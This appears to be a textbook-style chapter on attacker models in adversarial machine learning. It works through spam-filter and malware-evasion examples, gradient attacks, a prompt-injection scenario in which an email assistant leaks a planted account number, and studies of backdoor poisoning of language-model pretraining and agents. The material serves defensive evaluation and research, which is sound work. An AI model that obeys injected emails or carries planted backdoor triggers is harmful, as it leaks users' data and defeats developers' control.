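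The objective can then measure what the assistant does. The designer plants a made-up account number in the test mailbox, sends the hostile email, and counts the runs in which the number reaches the attacker's address. If that happens in 7 runs out of 20, the objective is 0.35. This check is clear, but it gives little guidance to a search for better attack emails, because an email that almost worked scores the same as one the assistant ignored. The designer could give partial credit when the assistant retrieves the email, and more when it drafts the forbidden reply. Because an unsent draft doesn't leak the number, she should still report the final action separately.

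### What the attacker knows

Biggio and Roli write the attacker's knowledge as a tuple, a list of items in a fixed order:

θ = (*D*, *X*, *f*, *w*)

*D* is the training data, *X* the set of features, *f* the learning algorithm together with the function it minimises in training, and *w* the trained parameters. In the invented spam filter, *D* is the several thousand labelled emails, *X* is the list of words the filter looks for, *f* is the method that fits a linear classifier, and *w* is the weights, such as +3 for "prize". A hat over a letter means that the attacker has only an estimate of the true value or a substitute for it, and the four standard levels of knowledge differ in which letters have hats.

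| Level | Tuple | The spammer's position |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect knowledge (white-box) | (*D*, *X*, *f*, *w*) | She has the filter's weights and can calculate the best change to any email |
| Limited knowledge, surrogate data (grey-box) | (*D̂*, *X*, *f*, *ŵ*) | She knows the word list and the learning method, and trains a copy on mail she has collected |
| Limited knowledge, surrogate learner (grey-box) | (*D̂*, *X*, *f̂*, *ŵ*) | She knows the word list but not the learning method, and trains some other classifier |
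| "Zero" knowledge (black-box) | (*D̂*, *X̂*, *f̂*, *ŵ*) | She guesses the word list too, and learns what she can by sending emails |

An attacker may also choose a surrogate learner when she knows the real one, if the real one is too awkward to optimise against.

The tuple omits the feedback the attacker gets from the classifier, which Biggio and colleagues had listed in their earlier paper. This feedback strongly affects how much the attacker can learn. If the spam filter returned its raw score, a spammer could send one email with "prize" and one without, see the score fall by 3, and conclude that the word's weight is 3. She could do the same for every other word. If she saw only whether each message arrived, she would need more queries and would learn less. Bitton, Maman and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems*, therefore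 list what an attacker can access separately from what she knows. An attacker might know exactly which model a company uses, because the model is public, but have no access to the company's servers. Their 11 kinds of access include queries that return scores, queries that return only decisions, and data similar to the training data.

Even the black-box attacker in the table knows a good deal. Biggio and Roli argue that she must at least know the system's task and have some idea of which changes could affect its features. Some malware detectors, for example, run a program and record what it does. Padding a program with code that never runs will not affect such a detector, so the attacker has to find out what kind of features it uses. For an image classifier this is obvious, because the features are the pixels. She can also guess the kind of training data, since a network that tells animals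 apart must have learned from pictures of animals.

Research on sponge examples shows how attackers make up for missing knowledge. *The Impact of Uniform Inputs on Activation Sparsity and Energy-Latency Attacks* (2024) compares two ways of making them for image models. One follows the model's gradient, which indicates how each small change to the input would affect the result, and requires full knowledge of the model. The other is a genetic algorithm, which keeps and recombines the inputs that work best, and requires no knowledge of the model's insides. *Energy-Latency Attacks* (2025) notes that the genetic algorithm can take prohibitively long, partly because the target slows down as the attack improves. The same survey describes how Müller and colleagues avoided the search by submitting almost uniform images. Their attacker doesn't know the model, but knows that the hardware saves energy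 by skipping zeros and that such images leave few zeros to skip.

### Surrogate models and transfer

An attacker without the target's weights can develop her attack on a surrogate model. She collects data from a similar source, perhaps labels them by querying the target, and trains the surrogate on them. She then uses her full access to the surrogate to work out an attack, which she tries on the target. An attack that works on both models is said to transfer. If it fails on the target, she can use the target's outputs to improve the surrogate and try again.

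Suppose a spammer trains a filter on mail she has collected herself, and it weights "prize" at +2.6, "urgent" at +2.1 and "meeting" at −2.4. All three weights differ from the real filter's. An email with "urgent" and "prize" scores 4.7 on her copy, and the best two changes are to disguise "prize" and insert "meeting", which bring the score to −0.3. The same changes bring the score to −0.5 on the real filter, and the email gets through. The attack transferred because roughly the same words matter in both filters.

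Now suppose she collected her mail at a university, and her copy has also learned a weight of −2.6 for "seminar". Her best changes are to disguise "prize" and insert "seminar", which give the email a score of −0.5 on the copy. The real filter has no weight for "seminar", so it gives the email a score of 2 and catches it. A spammer with better data would have got through, so the failed attack doesn't mean the filter is secure.

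Biggio and Roli report that, in an earlier experiment with colleagues, attacks transferred with high probability between models trained with the same algorithm on different data. They consider this the first demonstration that adversarial examples transfer, at least in a grey-box setting. Later researchers also found transfer between different kinds of learning algorithm. Serban and colleagues take this as evidence that different algorithms learn similar boundaries between classes, and conclude that an attacker doesn't need precise knowledge of the target. This work dates from 2020 or earlier and mostly concerns classifiers, so it does not establish how well a prompt injection practised on one language model works on another.

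### The case for and against a white-box attacker

Biggio and Roli recommend testing against an attacker with perfect knowledge to get a worst-case result. One reason is that secrets leak when employees leave or suppliers keep copies, and developers sometimes build on a model that anyone can download. Biggio and colleagues advise designers to assume as little as they realistically can about what will stay secret. Rios Insua and colleagues, who criticise the white-box assumption, concede that an attacker who moves after the defender has time to watch the system and learn about it.

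The other reason is that a white-box result covers weaker attackers. A spammer with the real weights can do anything a spammer with a surrogate can, since she can choose to ignore the weights. In the earlier example, the filter still caught 31 of 100 spam emails after a spammer who knew every weight made two changes to each. A less informed spammer limited to two changes per email cannot bring that number below 31. This holds only if both spammers have the same goal and limits, and if the designer found the best changes.

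A grey-box result is harder to interpret because it depends on the data the simulated attacker collected, the surrogate she trained and the number of queries she sent. A real attacker may do better at each. Testing against surrogates still helps to show how much protection secrecy adds.

The objection to assuming perfect knowledge is that real attackers may not have it. Rios Insua and colleagues write that perfect knowledge is almost never realistic, except perhaps for insiders, and regard the grey-box attacker as the most common kind in security. Serban and colleagues argue more generally that an attacker model describes a hypothetical attacker, who may bear no relation to real ones. Surveys of practitioners are one source of evidence about what attackers can obtain in practice.

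The objection matters when protecting a system against better-informed attackers makes it worse against ordinary ones. Suppose filter A catches 93 of 100 spam emails from ordinary spammers and 60 of 100 from spammers who know its weights, while filter B catches 96 and 40. A designer who looks only at the white-box test will choose A. If nobody ever obtains the weights, A will let through three more spam emails in every hundred than B would have, with no benefit in return.

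I think the two sides are partly answering different questions. The white-box test shows how bad an attack could get under the stated limits, which no assumption about secrecy can establish. It doesn't show how much a designer should give up to prevent the worst case, because that depends on how likely the worst case is.

### When the designer does not know the attacker's aims

The approach also assumes that the designer can write down what the attacker wants, but she may not know. Rios Insua and colleagues mention goals as different as making money, damaging a reputation and causing deaths. Some of this uncertainty is harmless, because attackers with different motives can share a technical goal. A spammer who sells pills and one who enjoys annoying people both want their mail delivered. But the designer needs a different objective function for a competitor who wants the filter to block a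 company's invoices.

Game theory doesn't remove the problem. Dalvi and colleagues' game between a spammer and a filter assumes common knowledge, meaning each player knows the other's costs and gains. Adversarial risk analysis drops this assumption. The defender puts probabilities on the attacker's choice and picks the defence with the best expected result for herself. *Insider threat modeling* (2019) describes two ways to get these probabilities. The defender can state them directly from experience, or model how the attacker would decide and put probabilities on the attacker's preferences and beliefs.

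Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial classification: An adversarial risk analysis approach*, worked out the second way for a spam filter whose attacker may insert one harmless word per email. Suppose a spammer gains 5 if an email is delivered, loses 5 if the filter catches it and pays 0.5 to insert a word. She thinks an email containing "prize" has a 90 per cent chance of being caught as it stands and a 40 per cent chance with "meeting" added. Leaving it alone is worth 0.1 × 5 − 0.9 × 5 = −4. Adding the word is worth 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 5 − 0.5 = 0.5, so she adds it. If she thought the filter would catch the altered email 88 per cent of the time, adding the word would be worth −4.3 and she would leave the email alone. (Naveiro and colleagues also give the spammer a taste for risk, which this example leaves out.)

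The defender doesn't know these numbers, so she draws them at random from distributions that express her uncertainty and solves the spammer's problem for each draw. If the spammer adds "meeting" in 700 of 1,000 draws, the defender gives that attack a probability of 0.7.

The filter then uses this probability to judge an incoming email. Suppose 40 per cent of mail is spam, and an email arrives in which "prize" and "meeting" are the only words on the filter's list. In clean data, 1 per cent of legitimate mail looks like this, but only 0.2 per cent of spam does. An ordinary filter compares 0.6 × 0.01 = 0.006 for legitimate mail with 0.4 × 0.002 = 0.0008 for spam and delivers the email. The defender also considers that it might once have contained only "prize", as 5 per cent of spam does. If spammers add "meeting" to such emails with probability 0.7, and leave spam that already has both words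 unchanged with probability 0.3, the figure for spam is:

0.4 × (0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.002) ≈ 0.0142

The probability that the email is spam is now about 70 per cent. Whether to block it depends on the defender's preferences. Naveiro and colleagues score a correct decision as 1 and a delivered spam email as −1, and in one setting they score a blocked legitimate email as −5. With those values, the filter should still deliver this email.

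Rios Insua and colleagues report a test of adversarial risk analysis on 4,601 emails, 1,813 of them spam. An ordinary naive Bayes filter, which treats words as independent, was 88.6 per cent accurate on unaltered mail and 76.1 per cent accurate under attack. The filter built with adversarial risk analysis was 91.9 per cent accurate under attack. It also blocked far less legitimate mail, though the difference is smaller than the published table suggests. The table gives the ordinary filter a false positive rate of 0.680, which is incompatible with its accuracy, whereas 0.068 would fit.

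The comparison favours the new filter, because the simulated spammer's preferences were set to the averages that the defender had assumed. Naveiro and colleagues also tried spammers whose estimates of their chance of being caught differed from the defender's assumption. Accuracy stayed above 87 per cent, and the method was more robust than the game-theoretic solution when the differences were large. These results support the claim that the method copes with uncertainty about an attacker's beliefs. Because these spammers all still wanted to get spam delivered, the tests provide little evidence about how the method performs when the defender is wrong about the attacker's aim.

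The method requires the defender to supply distributions for the attacker's gains, costs and attitude to risk, as well as the attacker's estimate of the chance of being caught. That estimate depends on what the attacker thinks the defender believes, which depends in turn on what the defender thinks the attacker will do. Naveiro and colleagues stop this regress at the point where the defender has no more information, and use a deliberately vague distribution there.

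The calculation can also be slow. For an email with ten listed words, the filter has to consider 11 possible originals. With 1,000 draws for each, it has to solve the spammer's problem 11,000 times. If the spammer could change any of the 54 words in the experiment, there would be 2⁵⁴, or about 18 quadrillion, possible manipulations. Naveiro and colleagues reduce the work by sampling the possible originals and limiting the attacks they consider.

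Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*, do most of the work during training, when their model learns from a distribution of attacks, so that it can classify new inputs quickly. Adversarial training, the standard method of training a model on worst-case inputs, is the limiting case in which the defender puts all the probability on a single attack and uses a single set of model parameters. A designer who prepares only for the worst case is therefore also making an extreme probability judgement. Arce and colleagues report that training on a distribution can protect against kinds of attack that were not in it.

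A simpler approach is to describe a few types of attacker and give each a probability, as *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty* (2021) does in a game between a classifier and an attacker of unknown type. The designer choosing between filters A and B could do this with two types, spammers who know the weights and spammers who don't. If a share *q* of spam comes from those who know the weights, A catches 93 − 33*q* of every 100 spam emails and B catches 96 − 56*q*. A catches more only if *q* is above 3/23, or about 13 per cent, so the designer needs to judge only whether *q* is likely to be above or below that figure.

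## Describing the attacker: what can be changed, and by how much

The last part of an attacker model is capability, which covers what data the attacker can change and by how much. A spammer who can change twenty words in each email is more dangerous than one who can change only two, even if both have the same goal and the same knowledge of the filter. The designer has to choose these limits carefully, because the simulation will not include any attack outside them.

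### Attack influence and the feasible set

Biggio and colleagues define capability by asking whether the attacker influences the training data, the test data or both, whether she alters the proportions of the classes, how many samples of each class she controls, and which features she can change and by how much. The answers for two spammers might look like this:

| | Spammer who evades the filter | Spammer who poisons it |
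|---|---|---|
| Data she influences | Test data | Training data |
| Share of spam | Stays at 40 per cent | Rises from 40 to 43 per cent |
| Samples she controls | Her own spam, no legitimate mail | 50 of next month's 1,000 training emails |
| Changes she can make | At most two words per email | Any words, with the label "spam" |

In Barreno's taxonomy, the first spammer's attack is exploratory and the second's is causative. The second spammer also changes the class proportions just by sending her emails, which designers can easily overlook. Of the other 950 emails, 40 per cent (380) are spam, and her 50 bring the total to 430 in 1,000, or 43 per cent. A filter that learns how common spam is would become slightly more likely to classify any email as spam.

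Together the answers determine the feasible set, which is all the changes to the data that the designer assumes the attacker can make. Suppose the evading spammer can disguise "urgent" and "prize" in the email from the first example, and can also insert "meeting". With at most two of these changes, she can produce seven versions of the email, including the original. They score 5, 3, 2.5, 2, 0.5, 0 and −0.5. The filter stops only emails that score above zero, so the last two get through.

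In the next step, the designer searches this set for the attacker's best choice. If the set leaves out changes that real attackers can make, she will underestimate the damage. If it includes changes that nobody can make, she may add a defence against an impossible attack.

### Distance limits on images

An image has too many possible altered versions to list. If the brightness of each pixel in a three-pixel image can change by up to 4 levels in either direction, there are already 9 × 9 × 9 = 729 versions. Researchers therefore usually define the set of allowed versions as all images whose distance from the original is no greater than a limit, often written ε. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) uses "threat model" to mean only a distance function and a limit, which is much narrower than the term's usual meaning in security.

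Three distances are common. L1 adds up the sizes of the changes to all the pixels. L2 squares the changes, adds the squares and takes the square root. L-infinity is the size of the largest single change. Suppose the original pixels are (120, 80, 252) on a scale from 0 for black to 255 for white:

| | Spread-out change | Concentrated change |
|---|---|---|
| New pixels | (124, 76, 248) | (130, 80, 252) |
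| L1 | 4 + 4 + 4 = 12 | 10 + 0 + 0 = 10 |
| L2 | √(16 + 16 + 16) ≈ 6.9 | √100 = 10 |
| L-infinity | 4 | 10 |

An L1 limit of 11 allows only the concentrated change, while an L2 limit of 8 or an L-infinity limit of 5 allows only the spread-out one.

The choice of distance also affects what the attack looks like. Under L-infinity each pixel has its own allowance, so an attacker loses nothing by changing them all. Under L1 the pixels share one allowance, so she does best to use it on the few that affect the classifier most. L2 also has a shared allowance, but it squares each change, so large changes use up disproportionately more of it. A change of 10 to one pixel uses about as much as a change of 5.8 to each of three. Biggio and Roli accordingly associate L2 and L-infinity with faint changes across the whole image, and L1 with scattered, strongly altered pixels that look like salt and pepper.

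The limit of two words per spam email belongs to the same family. Researchers call it an L0 limit because it restricts how many features can change but not by how much.

A box constraint adds a lowest and a highest permitted value for each pixel, which keeps the result a valid image. In the example, an L-infinity limit of 5 would let the third pixel rise from 252 to 257, but the box stops it at 255. The designer can also keep part of an image unchanged by setting both bounds for each pixel there to its original value. Biggio and Roli recommend this for attacks in the physical world, where an attacker can put a sticker on a stop sign but can't alter the sky behind it.

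### When no real object matches the changed features

An attacker who uploads an image file can set each pixel freely, but other attackers have less control over the features. For example, the Android malware detector DREBIN describes an app by a long list of zeros and ones, which record whether the app asks for a certain permission, contains a certain web address, and so on. A simulated attacker can flip any entry, but a real one has to build an app that produces the new list. An app that steals money by sending text messages needs permission to send them. If the simulation changes that entry to zero, the detector may classify the list as harmless, but no working version of the malware matches it.

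Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, call the real objects the problem space and their numerical descriptions the feature space. Going from an app to its features is easy. Going back is hard, because many apps can share one description and many descriptions belong to no app. They therefore propose that anyone designing an attack on real objects should state four constraints:

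- **Available transformations:** what the attacker can do to the object. She might be able to add code to an app but not remove any.
- **Preserved semantics:** what the object must still do afterwards. Malware has to go on stealing, which the attacker can check by running tests before and after the change.
- **Plausibility:** whether the object would look genuine to a person who inspected it.
- **Robustness to preprocessing:** whether the change survives ordinary cleaning. Code that never runs is useless to the attacker if the defender's software deletes it before classification.

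Meeting these constraints often changes features the attacker didn't want to change, which Pierazzi and colleagues call side-effect features. Suppose a linear detector gives a malicious app a score of 1.5 and flags anything above zero. Adding a feature with a weight of −2 would lower the score to −0.5. But the code that produces this feature also needs a web address with a weight of +0.8, so the modified app scores 0.3 and is still flagged. The attacker then has to add more code or look for different code.

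Pierazzi and colleagues prove that a successful attack on the real object exists only if one exists in the feature space. They also prove that the reverse holds if the attacker can make every permitted feature change on the real object, as she can with the pixels of an image file. A designer who finds no successful feature changes can therefore rule out successful real attacks if her feasible set contains every description a real object could produce, but a small distance limit usually excludes some of these descriptions.

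In their Android experiment, they cut working pieces of code out of harmless apps and transplanted them into malware, behind conditions that are never true but that a code analyser can't easily recognise as such. The malware therefore never ran the new code, but the detector still counted its features. Each piece could add at most one permission, and none that Android lists as dangerous. The dataset contained about 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018, and the simulated attacker knew everything about the detector. Excluding apps on which the transplanting software crashed, every modified app evaded detection, usually after less than 100 seconds of code modification. They checked that the apps still worked by installing and running them in an emulator, which can't explore everything an app does.

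The same attack defeated Sec-SVM, a version of the detector hardened by making its weights more even, as suggested earlier for the spam filter. The attacker had to add more features to get past Sec-SVM, so it was harder to evade by the usual distance measure. But the finished apps were similar in size and other statistics to those that evaded the ordinary detector, presumably because one transplant can add many features at once. Pierazzi and colleagues conclude that counting changed features had overestimated Sec-SVM's robustness.

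### The dispute over imperceptible changes

Most research on adversarial examples has used small distance limits. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) objects that real attackers seldom work under such limits. In well over fifty papers on defences, the attacker received a randomly chosen image and could alter it only within a small distance. Gilmer and colleagues looked for real systems that would impose different kinds of limit:

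| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A version that nobody can tell from the original | They found no compelling example |
| Any version that keeps the content | An illegal stream of a boxing match that has to get past a copyright detector |
| Anything that doesn't look suspicious | A disguise that has to fool face recognition while guards look on |
| Anything that carries the required content | Spam or working malware |
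| Anything at all | An attempt to unlock a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

Someone showing a pirated boxing match can crop the video or add borders, because viewers will put up with both. An attacker who wants cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over, which requires no knowledge of machine learning. Gilmer and colleagues also describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits ordinary, unaltered images until the classifier gets one wrong. Many defences against small changes make this attack easier because they increase the number of mistakes on ordinary images.

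The best defence for handwritten digits at the time was built to withstand changes of up to 0.3 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. It had no robustness to a less restricted attack that changed only background pixels, by any amount, so that a person could still read the digit. A cruder attack drew randomly placed lines across the image and needed a median of six attempts to cause an error.

Distance is also a poor measure of what people notice. Moving an image of one-pixel-wide black and white stripes sideways by one pixel turns every black pixel white and every white pixel black. The distance could hardly be larger, yet a viewer might see no difference. *The Efficacy of SHIELD under Different Threat Models* (2019) compares two altered photographs with the same L-infinity distance of 16. The change is plainly visible in a picture of mountains but not in one of a koala, although the koala's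 L2 distance is larger.

In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) concede that distance limits don't match real threats well. They still defend testing with small changes because a classifier that fails these tests will almost certainly fail against realistic attacks, though one that passes may fail against them too. Precise limits also let researchers compare defences and prove a claim wrong. Ian Goodfellow, who co-wrote both papers, notes in a dissenting passage of the earlier one that such research can be useful basic science even without a direct security application.

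The argument from necessity works when a real attacker can make all the small changes in the test. Someone who uploads image files can make them, and being able to make larger changes too only helps her. A malware author can't flip features one at a time, and someone with a can of paint can't set the individual pixels that a car's camera records. In these cases, failing the small-change test is weaker evidence of danger, because the successful change may be one that no real attacker can make.

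The test can also lead to choosing a model that makes more mistakes overall. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a comparison in which a defended model made more ordinary mistakes than an undefended one but fewer under attack. The defended model was the better choice only if attackers using the modelled attack were present at least 7.1 per cent of the time. This is the same kind of calculation as the choice between filters A and B in the previous section.

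Even defending against small changes has proved hard. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions* reports that progress on RobustBench, a public ranking of defended image classifiers, has plateaued. In *Position*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call robustness to small changes a "toy" problem that remains largely unsolved.

They add that language models lack even this imperfect limit. A picture of a cat should keep the label "cat" after a small change, so the designer can measure changes from the original picture. But a language model should refuse to produce dangerous instructions whatever the prompt, so there is no original prompt to measure from. Researchers therefore usually let the attacker write anything. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) instead limits the attacker's computing effort, measured by the number of arithmetic operations an attack requires. The paper acknowledges that this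 is only a theoretical stand-in for effort, since it ignores constraints such as memory speed and how much of the work can run in parallel.

### Counting poisoned documents

Whether an attack appears possible can depend on the unit used to measure what the attacker can change. In pretraining, developers train a language model on an enormous collection of public text, which an attacker can add to by publishing web pages. Earlier studies assumed the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of this collection, such as 0.1 per cent. Larger models train on more text, so the same percentage means many more documents, and poisoning seems to become impractical as models grow.

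In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities tested whether the percentage is what matters. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), each on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a standard ratio for efficient training. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the text at random and repeated every combination three times, which made 72 models.

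The backdoor was meant to make a model produce gibberish whenever it read a trigger phrase. Each poisoned document consisted of the beginning of an ordinary text, the trigger and several hundred random tokens. To test a model, the researchers measured the perplexity of its output, or how unpredictable the text was, with and without the trigger. They counted the attack as a success if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

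The attack failed with 100 documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035 per cent of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016 per cent for the largest.

Suppose a designer had tested only the smallest model and written 0.0035 per cent into her attacker model as the amount needed. For the largest model, she would have concluded that the attacker needed about 5,400 documents, or about 155,000 under the earlier assumption of 0.1 per cent. She might well have decided that nobody could insert so many and dismissed an attack that needed only 250. An attacker who can publish 250 pages has the same capability however much other text the developer collects, so a count describes that capability correctly.

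Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in further experiments. In one, they trained a 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German when a trigger appeared. In another, they poisoned fine-tuning, the later training that adapts a model to a purpose, so that the model would obey harmful requests containing a trigger. The number of poisoned examples remained the main factor even when the clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000.

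Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors planted in pretraining survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant, and they found that continued training on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor. They studied only a few simple behaviours and did not know whether complicated ones would need more examples. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that the largest model tested was much smaller than the leading ones, and that producing gibberish is very different from stealing data. The result makes data-stealing backdoors more plausible but doesn't show that 250 documents would be enough to plant one.

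Later work on fine-tuning suggests that the number of poisoned examples an attacker needs varies widely. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) puts the threshold at around 50 for a backdoor that makes a model answer "Sure". *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 training runs meant to plant a hidden tool call in an agent. None succeeded with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when these made up 49 per cent of the data, and success became common only from about 1,000. The studies used different models and standards of success, so the gap between 50 and 750 doesn't only reflect how hard each behaviour is to plant. *SilentCall* also reports that if poisoned examples outnumber clean ones, the model starts to misbehave without the trigger and becomes easy to catch. An attacker model for this attack should therefore state both the number of poisoned examples and their share of the data.

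### What an agent's attacker can write and what the agent can do

An attacker who targets an agent acts through it, so her capability depends partly on the agent's permissions. The designer should list every channel through which her text can reach the model, and the actions the agent may take.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) considers an attack on an agent that can run any command its model writes on the user's computer. The attacker can add documents making up to 0.1 per cent of the pretraining text, but has no access to the later training or the developers' instructions. The researchers tested two kinds of trigger. The first, a rare string of characters, works only if the attacker can also place it somewhere the agent will read it, such as a web page. The second is ordinary text that already occurs on the victim's computer, so the attacker doesn't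 need to place it there. This version worked far more often.

The backdoors survived later training on clean data, which Souly and colleagues had not tested, and worked better in larger models. All the models trained on the same amount of text, so any given percentage of poison was the same amount for each model. The experiment therefore can't show whether a count or a percentage is the right unit for this attack.

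For the hypothetical email assistant, a designer might list these channels:

| Channel | Can an outsider write to it? |
|---|---|
| Incoming email | Yes, with any wording she likes |
| Old emails that the assistant retrieves | Yes, because her earlier emails stay in the mailbox |
| The monthly retraining data | Yes, if the developers include her correspondence |
| The outside provider's pretraining text | Yes, by publishing web pages |
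| The developers' instructions | No |

The assistant can search the mailbox, write a reply and send it. If it can send to any address without approval, an outsider who controls one incoming email may be able to obtain a confidential document. If the user has to approve every new recipient, the outsider can still write the same email, but it may only produce a draft.

A limit on changed words would make little sense here, because the attacker writes her emails from scratch. The designer could instead limit the number of emails, specifying that an outsider can send 20 in a month, with any content, but cannot alter the developers' instructions or the model. The designer would also specify that the assistant can search all mail and send to any address. The wording of the emails is left open, so the simulation has to search for wording that works.

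## Simulating an attack as an optimisation problem

An attacker model describes what an attacker wants, knows and can change, but not what she will do. To predict that, the designer assumes the attacker is rational, then searches for the attack that best serves her goal within her limits. This is an optimisation problem, a search for the option that scores highest on some measure.

### The general form

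In slightly simplified notation, Biggio and Roli write the problem as:

*S*⋆ ∈ arg max goal(*S′*, θ), with *S′* chosen from Φ(*S*)

*S* is the data the attacker starts with, such as spam she wants to send or training samples she can tamper with. *S′* is an altered version of that data, chosen from the feasible set Φ(*S*). Her objective function is goal(*S′*, θ). "Arg max" picks out the version that scores highest on it, which is *S*⋆. The formula uses ∈ ("is one of") because several versions can tie.

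The symbol θ again stands for the attacker's knowledge. It appears in the objective because she can use only what she knows to calculate how good an attack is. A spammer who has the filter's weights calculates the true score of each altered email, while one with a surrogate calculates the surrogate's score.

### Two spam filters worked by hand

Two hypothetical linear filters each label an email spam if its score is above zero. Both add a fixed bias of −0.5 to every score.

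| Word | Weight in filter A | Weight in filter B |
|---|---|---|
| free | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| winner | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| click | 0.7 | 1.5 |
| meeting | −1.5 | −0.7 |
| thanks | −0.3 | −0.7 |
| invoice | −0.2 | −0.6 |

An email containing "free", "winner" and "click" scores 3.0 + 0.8 + 0.7 − 0.5 = 4.0 under filter A and 1.5 + 1.5 + 1.5 − 0.5 = 4.0 under filter B, so an ordinary test on this email would not distinguish the filters.

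The spammer knows all the weights. She can disguise a word that is in the email or insert one that is not, up to some maximum number of changes. Biggio and colleagues write her problem as:

minimise *w*₁*x′*₁ + *w*₂*x′*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x′*ₙ, with at most *n*max of the *x′* different from the original *x*

Each *x* is 1 if the email contains the word and 0 if it doesn't, *x′* is its value after the attack, and *w* is the word's weight. The spammer's objective is the score with its sign reversed, so maximising the objective is the same as minimising the score. The bias is left out because changing the email doesn't affect it.

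To solve the problem, the designer goes through the words from largest to smallest absolute weight. She disguises each word present that has a positive weight and inserts each absent word that has a negative weight, stopping when she has used up the allowed changes.

| Changes | Latest change under A | Score under A | Latest change under B | Score under B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 4.0 | none | 4.0 |
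| 1 | disguise "free" | 1.0 | disguise "free" | 2.5 |
| 2 | insert "meeting" | −0.5 | disguise "winner" | 1.0 |
| 3 | disguise "winner" | −1.3 | disguise "click" | −0.5 |
| 4 | disguise "click" | −2.0 | insert "meeting" | −1.2 |

The email gets past filter A after two changes and filter B after three, because B spreads its weight more evenly over the spam words. Under B, the spammer could disguise the three spam words in any order, and the sign ∈ allows for such ties.

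This method finds the exact optimum because every change counts equally towards the limit and each change lowers the score by a fixed amount, whatever else the spammer does. The best two changes are therefore the two that individually lower the score most. The largest filters that Biggio and colleagues tested had 20,000 words, which makes about 200 million possible pairs of changes for each email. Sorting the words once avoids having to try every pair.

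The answer depends on the feasible set as much as on the filter. If the spammer could insert words but not disguise any, inserting all three harmless words would lower the email's score from 4.0 to 2.0 under either filter, and both filters would still catch it.

### Following the gradient

Ranking features by weight doesn't work for a nonlinear model, such as a neural network, because the effect of changing one feature can depend on the others. The designer can still use the gradient to find which small change to the current input would lower the score fastest. The gradient lists how quickly the score changes as each feature increases.

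Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a paper first presented in 2013, used the gradient to simulate evasion of such models. They state the problem as:

minimise *g*(*x′*), with *d*(*x*, *x′*) ≤ *d*max

Here *g* is the model's score, positive for malicious inputs, *x* is the original input, *x′* the altered one, *d* a measure of distance and *d*max the attack strength. Projected gradient descent takes a step in the direction that lowers the score fastest, recalculates the gradient at the new point and steps again. If a step goes beyond *d*max, the point is moved back to the edge of the permitted region, which is called projection.

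For example, suppose a detector with two features gives a malicious file the score 11 − 2*a* − *ab*, where *a* and *b* are the amounts the attacker has added to the features, and flags every file that scores above zero. The attacker must keep the L2 distance from the original file, √(*a*² + *b*²), to at most 5.

At the start both amounts are zero and the score is 11. Raising *a* lowers the score at a rate of 2, while raising *b* has no effect. With a step of 1.5 times these rates, *a* goes up by 3 and the score falls to 5. Because *a* is now 3, raising *b* lowers the score at a rate of 3, while raising *a* still lowers it at a rate of 2. The next step adds 3 to *a* and 4.5 to *b*, giving (6, 4.5), at a distance of 7.5 from the start. Projection shrinks both amounts by a third, to (4, 3), at a distance of 5. The score there is 11 − 8 − 12 = −9, and the file gets through.

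The lowest score within the limit is about −9.01, so two steps have almost reached it. An attacker who tested the features separately would have done much worse. Using the whole allowance on *a* gives a score of 1, which the detector still flags, and using it all on *b* leaves the score at 11.

Biggio, Corona and colleagues tried the method on detectors of malicious PDF files, using 500 malicious and 500 harmless files. The features counted how often each of about 100 keywords occurred in a file. Removing an object from a PDF can break the file, but adding one is easy, so the simulated attacker could only raise the counts. Counts must also be whole numbers, but a gradient step may change a count by a fraction, such as 0.3. In such cases the method moves to the permitted neighbouring point whose direction agrees best with the gradient.

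Linear detectors almost always failed after the attacker added 5 to 10 keywords. An attacker who trained a surrogate on just 100 files labelled by the target detector did only slightly worse than one who knew everything.

Gradient-based search can also fail against nonlinear detectors. Far from the training data, a neural network's score can be almost flat, so the gradient is close to zero and the search has no direction to follow. Biggio, Corona and colleagues therefore added a "mimicry" term to the objective, which rewards the altered file for resembling known harmless files. The term moves the search towards regions where harmless files are common and the score is more likely to be low. This made attacks on neural networks and some other nonlinear detectors much more successful, but it hindered attacks on linear detectors, where the plain gradient already pointed the right way and the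 detour used up changes. Even when the designer knows everything about the model, the search may therefore not come near the worst case.

According to Biggio and Roli, deep-learning researchers later independently rediscovered attacks based on projected gradients. The procedure is the same for a classifier with many classes, but the objective compares the score of a wrong class with that of the true class, as in the stop-sign example.

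### The most confident error or the smallest change

Instead of minimising the score within a limit, the designer could look for the smallest change that produces an error. According to Biggio and Roli, the researchers who drew attention to adversarial images in 2014 did this to find out what deep networks had learned, not to test their security. They expected the smallest changes to be visible alterations of the object or the background, and were surprised to find them almost imperceptible. Many people have since assumed that an adversarial example must involve a minimal change, which Biggio and Roli call a misconception. For security testing, they recommend limiting the attacker's changes and assuming that she makes the model as confident as possible in the wrong answer within that limit.

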